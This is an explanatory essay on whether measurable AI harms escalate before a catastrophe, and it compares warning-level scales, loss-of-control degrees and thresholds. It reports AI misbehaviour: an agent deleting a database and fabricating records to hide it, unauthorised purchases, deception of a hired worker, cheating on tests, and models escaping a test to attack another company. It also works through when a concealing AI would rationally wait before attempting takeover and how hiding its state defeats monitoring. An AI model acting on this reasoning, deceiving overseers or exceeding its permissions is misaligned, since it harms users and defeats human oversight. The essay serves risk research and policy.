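# Measuring how harms caused by AI escalate before a large catastrophe

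## What counts as an AI harm, a near miss and a catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm, most of it small. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers might cover AI, describes how Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022 that the airline then had to honour. By 2025 AI companies were facing lawsuits over deaths. Some researchers fear far greater harm from engineered pandemics, the collapse of power or payment systems, or AI that people can no longer control. Researchers who study how AI harms escalate want to know whether smaller, measurable harms will come before a very large catastrophe, if AI ever causes one.

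Much policy depends on whether smaller AI harms will come before a catastrophe. If they do, governments, insurers and developers can count them, watch the trend and act in time. Otherwise, a record of few harms is weak evidence of safety, and precautions have to be based on something other than past losses. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other, partly because "harm", "escalation" and "catastrophe" each have more than one meaning.

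### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafted to help governments compare their records, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident but has not yet done so. The OECD counts near misses as hazards.

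A driverless car's software might fail to recognise a person crouching in the road. If the car hits someone who has bent down to pick up a phone, that is an incident, and a death or serious injury would make it what the OECD calls a serious incident. If the person jumps clear, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. If the same software runs for a year in another city and nobody happens to crouch in front of the car, the fault is still a hazard because it could plausibly injure someone, but there has been no near miss. The collision will probably leave a police report, the near miss may leave no record, and the fault in the third case will not be recorded until somebody tests for it.

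People use "near miss" in different ways. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reserve the term for cases where harm was imminent. A wider usage includes any event that revealed how serious harm could happen, such as a car hitting a dummy on a test track. The wider usage matters more for AI because much of what people know about dangerous AI behaviour comes from tests. Hoffmann and Frase also compared two public collections of AI incidents. The number of incidents rose steeply in both, but the absolute numbers differed a lot, which they attributed to different definitions and ways of collecting cases.

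The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows small incidents to add up to a serious one, but some harm has no separate events to count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "standing condition", which is continuing, mostly low-severity harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. The paper's main example is psychological harm from conversations with chatbots. A database of single incidents will largely miss this kind of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of each incident separately, carries a warning that it does not capture diffuse harms such as lost jobs.

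### Three meanings of escalation

Someone who says that AI harms are escalating may mean that there are more incidents, that incidents are getting worse, or that each mile driven or message sent now does more harm on average. Simple arithmetic connects these quantities:

total harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, and severity is how bad each incident is, measured here in dollars. Total harm divided by exposure gives harm per unit of use, which equals the incident rate times average severity. The figures below are invented and cover a fleet of driverless taxis over three years.

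| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (exposure) | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Incidents | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Incidents per million miles | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average harm per incident | $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Worst single incident | $2 million | $2 million | $45 million |
| Total harm | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Harm per mile | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

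Between the first year and the second, incidents double, severity stays the same and harm per mile falls by 60%. A newspaper that counts crashes and an operator that measures harm per mile will both be correct when the newspaper reports that things are getting worse and the operator reports that they are improving.

In the third year there are fewer incidents and the incident rate falls again, but harm per mile rises by half. A single $45 million crash accounts for all the increase. Without it, the other 149 incidents would average about $100,000, as in earlier years, and harm per mile would be 15 cents. Statisticians call a pattern of event sizes heavy-tailed when rare, very large events make up much of the total. Under such a pattern, several quiet years can give a badly wrong idea of the average.

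Real data show a roughly similar split. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose AI and another of its use, both covering 2023 to 2025. Incidents about doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold. Over two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Meanwhile, the largest single losses seem to have grown. Air Canada's refund was small, but by 2025 the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

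Neither the fall in the incident rate nor the growth in losses is well established. The incident index mixes press reports and lawsuits with AI companies' own counts of banned accounts and of material they passed to a US child-protection centre. If a company polices its users more strictly, the index will rise even if harm stays level. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for firm conclusions about the rate. Their case that losses are getting bigger rests largely on a handful of lawsuits, and what a plaintiff demands can differ greatly from what a court would find. Still, the most severe harms could be getting worse even as incidents become less frequent.

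### Indicators and counterfactuals

A lagging indicator changes only after serious harm has occurred, while a leading indicator changes beforehand. In a fleet of self-driving taxis, deaths per million miles is a lagging indicator. The number of times a remote operator has to brake for a car might be a leading indicator, but someone would have to check past data to see whether it rises before crashes do.

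One measurement can be both a lagging and a leading indicator. A case of smallpox has already harmed one patient, but Gomez and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's rules oblige countries to report even a single case because of what may follow. Today's AI incidents are lagging indicators of small harms, and much of the argument about AI is over the open question of whether they are also leading indicators of large ones. When a harm is always present, its presence alone can't serve as a warning. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks compare fraud losses with a baseline.

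Any claim that an AI system caused a harm is also a claim about the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the system. If a human driver would have hit the same pedestrian at the same speed, the driverless car was involved in the death but its software made no difference to the outcome. Hoffmann and Frase include this test in their definition, under which an AI harm is one that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", is looser. The counterfactual also affects how totals should be read. A driverless fleet that kills ten people on roads where human drivers would have killed thirty has saved twenty lives, but an incident count would include only the ten deaths. Nearly all the public data on AI harm are incident counts, which don't subtract the harms that AI prevented.

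### Where catastrophe begins

No agreed threshold separates a catastrophe from a serious incident. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in the AGORA document archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which one of the largest AI models gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's amended law uses the same figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version of the California bill, which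 a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

Trout and colleagues set their threshold at $50 billion and call anything larger a societal-scale risk. Above that level, they expect private insurers to offer almost no cover. Their example of an event below the threshold is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world and cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $150 billion, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost about $20 trillion, are above it. Insurers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events, starting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

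A third threshold for catastrophe comes from a research paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level severity scale. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than one million deaths, at $100 billion in losses, or at less tangible damage on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

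| Source of the line | Name for what lies beyond it | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| Trout and colleagues | Societal-scale risk | No figure | Over $50 billion in losses |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic (level 5 of 5) | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more |

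The expert study's threshold for a catastrophe is 20,000 times California's when measured in people harmed, but only 100 times when measured in money. An AI-run cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 60 patients would count as a catastrophe under California's law but rate 3 out of 5 for physical harm on the experts' scale. Other researchers set even higher thresholds. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels, with the September 2001 attacks on the third and the sixth starting at 500 million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. The OECD defines an "AI disaster" without a number, as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its ability to cope using its own resources. The same power failure could therefore be a disaster on a small island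 but not in Germany.

The thresholds also set very different ratios of financial loss to casualties. California's two figures work out at $20 million for each person killed or badly hurt, and those of Saeri and colleagues at $100,000 for each death. An event can therefore reach the top level of the second scale through financial losses alone, with very few deaths. In the main result from Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continue. Some of that probability may come from events that cause enormous financial losses but relatively few deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have focused on one type of harm and neglected the others.

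Whether smaller harms will come before the first AI catastrophe depends partly on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 50 deaths, the first catastrophe could easily be the first AI incident to kill more than a few people, which would leave little room for a series of escalating harms before it. If the threshold is a million, an attack that killed 5,000 people would count as a smaller harm and a warning. The prediction that smaller harms will come first is therefore much more likely to be right at the higher threshold, and two forecasters who disagree about it may only be using different thresholds.

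Most of the disagreement about how AI harms escalate is real, and there are four main views. Some people expect harms to rise through stages that good records would show, with near misses and limited disasters well before the worst event. Others think the worst event would come with no smaller ones before it, so the record could look reassuring until it happened. A third group doubts that there will be one large event and expects damage to accumulate across millions of people until the total is catastrophic. A fourth is sceptical of the trend itself and argues that incident counts are rising mainly because more people use AI and more people report what goes wrong.

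## The view that harms rise through stages that can be observed

People who expect AI harms to rise through visible stages usually argue that AI systems gain power gradually. Each generation of models can do somewhat more than the last, and users give them more access a little at a time. An assistant first drafts emails, then sends them, then makes payments, and perhaps some years later runs part of a hospital's computer network. If the assistant tends to hide its mistakes or ignore orders to stop, somebody should notice while it is still handling email.

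Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, point out that a malfunction does more damage where the stakes are high but is not necessarily more likely there. This supports the argument that smaller harms come first. If a fault is equally likely every time anyone uses a system, and a share p of those uses is high-stakes, then on average (1 − p)/p low-stakes failures will come before the first high-stakes one. If one use in a hundred is high-stakes, the average is 99 low-stakes failures, and there is only about a 10% chance of fewer than ten. The result would not hold for an AI system that behaved well until it controlled something important, because the fault would then be more likely in high-stakes uses.

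Supporters can also point to plenty of bad behaviour that has so far done little damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found that at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks involved cheating, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, an essay for the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, one of its AI security researchers describes "quiet, accumulating evidence" of such behaviour and complains that popular writing about AI mostly skips it.

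If failures arrive in a known order, people can use that order to act early. Three groups of researchers have tried to define the stages.

### Warning levels for loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the same institute, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts listed the preparations that might come before an attack, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and then watched for them. An indicator is a possible event on the list, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. For example, an AI system copying itself to an outside server is an indicator, and a log showing that a system did so is an indication. Nobody has yet shown that these indicators reliably come before serious harm, so they may not be leading indicators.

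The list has seven indicators of loss of control:

| Indicator | Behaviour to watch for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to comply, for instance by behaving better when it detects a test |
| Manipulation | Picking out vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings and exploiting them |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving things out |
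| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what anyone allowed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour through updates, user feedback and long use |

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of these. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to play a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the AI ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and nobody could have distinguished the two during training.

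The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels. The report's text refers to five levels, but its table has six, numbered 0 to 5:

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
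| 3, high | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together in one system; behaviour that was sporadic becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
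| 5, emergency | Control and containment have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale; or a system pursues its own goals with effects that cascade through infrastructure |

The rating rises when a behaviour moves from the laboratory into ordinary use, when isolated incidents become a pattern, and when several indicators appear together. Concealment and measurable harm raise it further. The highest ratings depend on whether people can still correct the system.

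A 2025 case shows how hard the scale can be to apply. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then made up more than 4,000 user records to cover the loss and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this event. Because it also involved concealment and real damage, it appears to meet most of the conditions for Level 4, but it was also an isolated incident in ordinary use, which puts it at Level 2.

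The lower levels describe all the evidence at a given time, while some of the Level 4 conditions describe a single case, so the table doesn't make clear whether meeting one of those conditions is enough to reach Level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's later *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* suggests that one is not enough, since it puts the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2 despite finding five indicators in them.

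Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level. They also concede that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed, that a system may already be in use at scale by the time it reaches Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If she is right, the official level will tend to lag behind the true one.

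It is also uncertain whether people would lose control gradually. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a gradual loss "most likely" in their summary, but in the chapter on warning levels they write only that it may happen that way. They base the claim on expert discussions and offer no data on how often control is lost slowly or suddenly.

### Degrees of loss of control

The institute's scale starts from behaviour, but Stix and colleagues start from how bad the result is and distinguish three degrees of severity. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

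Two measurements, severity and persistence, distinguish the degrees. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to stop, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and interrupting what it has already set in motion. For instance, engineers might switch off an AI that had released a virus and still have an epidemic to deal with.

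To see what other researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, but only 12 had an outcome specific enough for them to estimate its cost. They converted each cost to a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. It comes from a US government assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. The formula gives these scores for the 12 scenarios:

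| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks banks and bribes its overseers | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| Email assistants make Americans more anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems cause months of blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
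| A security AI locks staff out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists to start pandemics | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| Shutting down an automated economy causes a depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a virus that kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

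The graph's two axes show the same information, because Stix and colleagues could not find separate figures for persistence and used the same cost estimate for both measurements. Every scenario therefore has equal scores on the two and falls on the diagonal, as would a disaster that was enormous but over in an hour.

None of the 12 scenarios falls below the $1.4 billion line. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers do not normally use "loss of control" for events as small as those seen today, and they classify the Replit deletion as a deviation. They accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events, and that one event can cascade from a lower degree to a higher one.

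The table also has a large gap in the middle, because the reviewed literature has no scenario with a cost estimate between about $6 billion and $2 trillion. If harms rise in stages, that range should contain some of the last and clearest warnings before a catastrophe, yet researchers have described almost nothing there in enough detail to estimate its cost.

### Six phases of a type of harm

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks a whole type of harm instead of one system or event. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health agencies had to make decisions with late and patchy case counts, so they sorted the outbreak into phases such as emergence, acceleration and decline. The paper proposes six phases for AI incidents, each with its own set of policy responses.

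Unauthorised shopping is a convenient example to follow through all six. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but Operator bought the item without permission. The figures below are invented to illustrate what might happen as such agents spread.

| Phase | Purchases by AI agents | Unauthorised purchases | Per million | Average loss |
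|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No evidenced occurrence | 1 million | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2. Rare occurrence | 10 million | 20 | 2 | $40 |
| 3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated | 100 million | 2,000 | 20 | $150 |
| 4. Endemic and unmitigated | 500 million | 20,000 | 40 | $200 |
| 5. Endemic and mitigated | 1 billion | 10,000 | 10 | $60 |
| 6. Rare and mitigated | 2 billion | 2,000 | 1 | $30 |

In the first phase, nobody has reported an unauthorised purchase by an AI agent. This phase is called "no evidenced occurrence" because the harm may exist without anyone having detected it. In the "rare occurrence" phase, a few cases appear, at a very low rate relative to use. The "rapid expansion" phase begins when incidents grow faster than use and no effective control exists. For example, agents might make ten times as many purchases as before, but a hundred times as many unauthorised ones.

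The rate then levels off at a high level, and unwanted purchases become a routine part of shopping with an agent. Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it persists in a population in this way. Suppose banks start asking customers to confirm each payment. Incidents continue, but they are less frequent relative to use and cost less, so the harm is endemic and mitigated. Once incidents are both infrequent and minor, the harm is rare and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues consider this last phase a plausible long-term target, since the underlying risk never fully disappears.

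The third and sixth phases have the same number of incidents, although the problem is out of control in one and almost solved in the other. A harm can also return to an earlier stage. If the agents learned to click through the banks' confirmation step themselves, the harm would go from endemic and mitigated back to endemic and unmitigated.

Abraham and colleagues assign phases by comparing a harm's current level with its own long-run average and checking whether it has been rising over three months. Under their written rules, a level that is low but rising meets the conditions for both rare occurrence and rapid expansion, which is a flaw because early warning matters most at that point. The rules also don't account for severity, so the phase would not change if each unauthorised purchase began to cost ten times as much but the number of purchases stayed the same. Abraham and colleagues want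 panels of experts to make the final decision, with the statistics as one input.

### Behaviour, outcome and spread

The institute's levels mainly rank behaviour, Apollo's degrees rank outcomes, and the six phases rank how far a harm has spread through a population. The three scales therefore treat the Replit deletion differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat it as a sign of more serious control failures to come, because the assistant lied to avoid correction. Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation, because people regained control easily. Abraham and colleagues' method assigns phases to categories of events rather than to single events. The deletion would need to be part of a category, such as coding agents that destroy data, and a handful of reports would probably make that category a rare occurrence.

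Ranking two of Apollo's scenarios by how dangerously the AI behaves gives the opposite order from ranking them by estimated cost. In one, an AI that hacks banks copies itself in secret, steals billions and bribes people to approve its work, which would set off several of the institute's indicators at once. In the other, email assistants make people's messages more guarded, and after some years the population is more anxious, though no AI schemes or tries to preserve itself. Stix and colleagues estimate that the added anxiety costs about twice as much as the theft, because they assume that 2.7 million more Americans develop an anxiety disorder.

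Anyone who claims that harms rise in stages therefore has to specify which kind of stage they mean, and evidence for one kind does not automatically support the others.

### Whether harms follow the order of the scale

Critics object that ranking outcomes by severity does not predict the order in which they will happen. A hurricane has to pass through lower wind speeds to reach the highest category, so forecasters can watch it strengthen. Earthquakes also have a scale, but a magnitude 8 earthquake does not need a 6 and a 7 before it. Apollo's three degrees do not show which pattern AI harms would follow. The 12 scenarios are imagined, and not all of them escalate gradually. In one of the extinction scenarios, an AI causes no visible harm while it infects nearly everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them and kills most people within hours.

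Real harms can skip stages too. In Abraham and colleagues' own study of deepfakes, the harm went from dormant to endemic with no month in the outbreak phase.

The staged view could still partly hold in the extinction scenario. An AI able to carry out such a plan might well have lied, evaded its monitors or acquired resources beforehand, and the institute's indicators are meant to detect such behaviour. The view is therefore more defensible as a claim about behaviour than about damage, but it relies on people detecting behaviour that the AI would have strong reason to hide.

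A more modest defence is that a ranking helps people choose a response even if events do not follow its order. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The impossible cases call for investment now to limit what an AI system could attack, because a response afterwards would come too late. Abraham and colleagues would leave rare harms to routine monitoring and send investigators to those that are expanding or have become endemic without controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on its warning levels presents them as a guide to when policymakers should step in. This defence is useful, but it gives up the original claim that harms rise through stages.

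To show that the order is real, researchers would need to record when each behaviour was first seen in a test, in ordinary use, as a repeated pattern, and with measurable harm. Deception fits this order so far. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a test before GPT-4's release in 2023 in which the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. The Replit deletion happened about two years later. But one example proves little, especially because testers were looking for deception and few people were checking ordinary use as carefully. Drift is unlikely to fit the order, because it mostly happens after a model's release.

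Researchers would also have to count false alarms. If dozens of behaviours reach Level 2 and go no further, reaching it is weak evidence that a behaviour will get worse. If the view is right, serious failures should follow early indications clearly more often than they occur without them. Forecasters could test this by naming in advance the behaviours they expect to get worse. For types of harm, Abraham and colleagues propose estimating the probability of moving from each phase to every other. Frequent jumps from rare to endemic would count against the proposed order of the phases. Their model does not allow harms in the early phases to move backwards, so it could not show by itself that harms only move forwards. They have tried the phases on just two types of harm and acknowledge that neither the number nor the focus of the phases has been validated beyond those.

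Even good records may not settle the matter, because supporters can always reply that a missing stage occurred unnoticed. Sometimes that will be true, and CNAS warns that the full extent of misbehaviour by AI systems may be unknown. But if supporters give that reply every time, no evidence could count against them. They would need to say beforehand which stages their monitoring should catch, and accept a serious failure that skipped those stages as evidence that they were wrong. A successful warning also looks just like a false alarm in the records, because the later stages never occur if a company withdraws the system after an early indication.

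## The view that the worst catastrophe would come without smaller ones first

The argument for visible stages depends on a faulty AI system failing in small ways before it fails in large ones. An AI that understood its situation might instead behave well until it was strong enough to win a conflict with humans. The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. They set it out in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that makes a greater danger visible.

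Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. They allow that AI may cause smaller disasters first. But they claim that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system and provide little evidence about a superintelligence.

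### The argument from concealment

Together with an older claim about levels of ability, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI able to defeat humanity could also judge fairly well whether an attempt would succeed.
2. If people opposed its goals, a failed attempt would lead them to shut it down or retrain it. It would therefore wait until it expected to win.
3. Few levels of ability lie between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to stop, so developers will pass through that range quickly.
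4. Earlier disasters will come from weaker systems, or from people misusing them, and will reveal little about how a much stronger system would behave.
5. The first serious attempt at a takeover will therefore probably succeed, with no smaller version beforehand.

Whether an AI should wait before acting depends largely on whether it expects to keep running with the same goals. Let p be its chance of success if it acts today. If it waits, let q be the chance that it will still be running with the same goals once it is stronger, and r its chance of success then. An AI that cares only about succeeding should act today only if p is greater than q × r. If q is 90% and r is 95%, the product is about 86%, so the AI should wait even if it has an 80% chance of succeeding now. But if its developers are about to replace it and q is only 5%, then with the same r it should act today if p is above about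 5%.

Concealment could also make the safety record misleading. Developers who retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving may be left with only the misbehaviour they can't detect. Reported incidents would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy that the dangerous range is narrow. Apes that were a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon, and likewise an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's general introduction to the subject, gives the example of the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within about a year. Go shows that AI can pass quickly through the human range, but it is a single skill with a clear score. A takeover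 would require many skills, and AI might be far ahead of people in some and far behind in others.

### The 2020 exchange on plausible warning shots

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, put the claim about a narrow range to other AI safety researchers on an online forum. He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial share of governments, researchers and other relevant people much more worried about AI, and later specified that it must change the minds of more than half the sceptics. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world but only manages to take over North Korea. He found this implausible because few systems would be strong enough to do that but too weak to take over the world, and those few would probably realise they were too weak and wait.

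One respondent questioned whether the range was narrow. Very few people could come close to taking over the world, but many could kill or steal enough to alarm everyone else, and the same might be true of AI systems. The respondent predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert, and that the scandals would occasionally make the news. The respondent also accepted that a version of Kokotajlo's fear could come true, in which developers gradually eliminate these failures until only patient, treacherous AI systems remain.

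Kokotajlo concluded that much of the disagreement was about how many minds an event has to change. He accepted that his definition was unfair to a series of minor events, which could persuade as many sceptics as one dramatic event and was much more likely to happen.

In a related forum discussion, another participant gave rough odds, assuming that AI improves without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do the damage in question. They gave 90% to deliberate AI misconduct comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, and 60% to something that causes major damage, such as an AI secretly blowing up an enemy's building. They gave 20% to an AI trying and failing to take over the world. These are guesses, but they show how someone can expect many smaller harms and still doubt that a failed takeover attempt will be among them.

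### A mathematical version

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, borrows from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change suddenly when conditions change slowly. His example is the formula

V(x; a) = x³ − ax

Here x is the state of an AI system, for instance how far its behaviour has drifted from what people want, and a is a condition that changes slowly. V is like the height of a landscape on which a ball rolls downhill. The ball can rest only where the slope, 3x² − a, is zero, which happens at x = √(a/3) and x = −√(a/3). The curvature is 6x, so the positive point is the bottom of a valley, where the ball is stable, and the negative point is the top of a hill, beyond which the ground falls without limit.

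As a shrinks, the valley and the hilltop move towards each other and the barrier between them gets lower:

| a | Valley | Hilltop | Height of the barrier | Speed of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 0 or less | None | None | None | None |

Between the first row and the third, the resting point moves by less than one unit, while the barrier loses 99.9% of its height. When a reaches zero, the valley disappears and the ball rolls away. An observer watching only the ball's position would see a small, steady drift and then a runaway change.

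Perrier writes that the safe state disappears when the parameter *a* rises past a threshold, and suggests that *a* might be computing power or the strength of attacks on the system. But in this formula the safe state disappears when *a* falls, so it makes more sense to think of *a* as a shrinking safety margin.

Perrier assumes that a large AI harm would come without smaller ones first, so his model does not provide evidence for this. He sets the loss at zero on the safe side of the threshold and large on the other side, but he uses two incompatible rules for its size. Under one, the loss is enormous as soon as the system crosses, so the chance of a huge loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing. Under the other, the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, so a system that only just crossed would do little damage, and smaller harms could well come first. Perrier does not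 fit the model to any real AI system, and he says that what the parameter means is an open question.

The formula provides a possible leading indicator, which is how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. If the ball rolls at a speed equal to the slope, the last column of the table gives the rate at which it returns to the valley after a small push. That rate falls tenfold between a = 3 and a = 0.03, before any harm has occurred. Engineers who knew what to measure could look for this slowdown. An AI that hid its true state would defeat this test, so the case for a catastrophe without warning depends much more on concealment than on sudden jumps.

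### Whether smaller events will occur

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the way companies now build AI makes warning shots more likely than early writers assumed. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model may expect to lose its goals long before it could win. In the calculation above, this means q is low, and a desperate early attempt becomes rational. As an exception, the post mentions that a model could leave the attempt to its successors if it trusted them to share its goals.

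Uneven abilities are a problem for the first premise. A model might be very good at breaking into computers but poor at working out who is watching it, and so attempt something it can't finish. Slow or stalled progress would also allow more time for such mistakes. The post concludes only that the chance of prominent warning shots is too large to ignore, not that they are likely.

The number of systems matters too. If each of 200 independent AI systems had a 1% chance of wrongly believing that it could win, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. The first system to act is also likely to have overestimated its chances, which makes failure more likely. But copies of one model are not independent, and they may all make the same judgement, so that either all wait or all act at once. This reply is therefore weaker if a few companies supply most of the AI.

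Misuse and accidents don't require any strategy from the AI. A terrorist could use a chatbot to help make a weapon, or an AI could misread the controls of a power grid. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such disasters could happen, and give the example of an AI-assisted bioweapon that devastates the population, which would itself be a catastrophe by the usual thresholds. The argument that a catastrophe would come without smaller ones first is therefore about AI takeover, and a similar claim about pandemics or cyberattacks would need a different argument.

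AI incidents in the year to August 2026 show that models can misbehave in alarming ways well before they are able to defeat humanity. In the best-known of them, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Many people called it a warning shot, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, although the immediate consequences were limited. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from August 2026 whose title gives its author's estimate of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, treats these incidents as having disproved the idea of a sudden jump from harmless to deadly. That conclusion is too strong, because the incidents can't show how a model would behave once it was able to defeat humanity. The post itself gives people only a 30% chance of spotting and stopping a rogue AI of that kind.

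### Whether anyone would read them correctly

A warning shot changes policy only if people notice it, blame AI and know what to do next. Researchers who doubt that a warning shot will have this effect have listed conditions for it, which the table below applies to a pandemic that terrorists start with help from AI.

| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Plausible |
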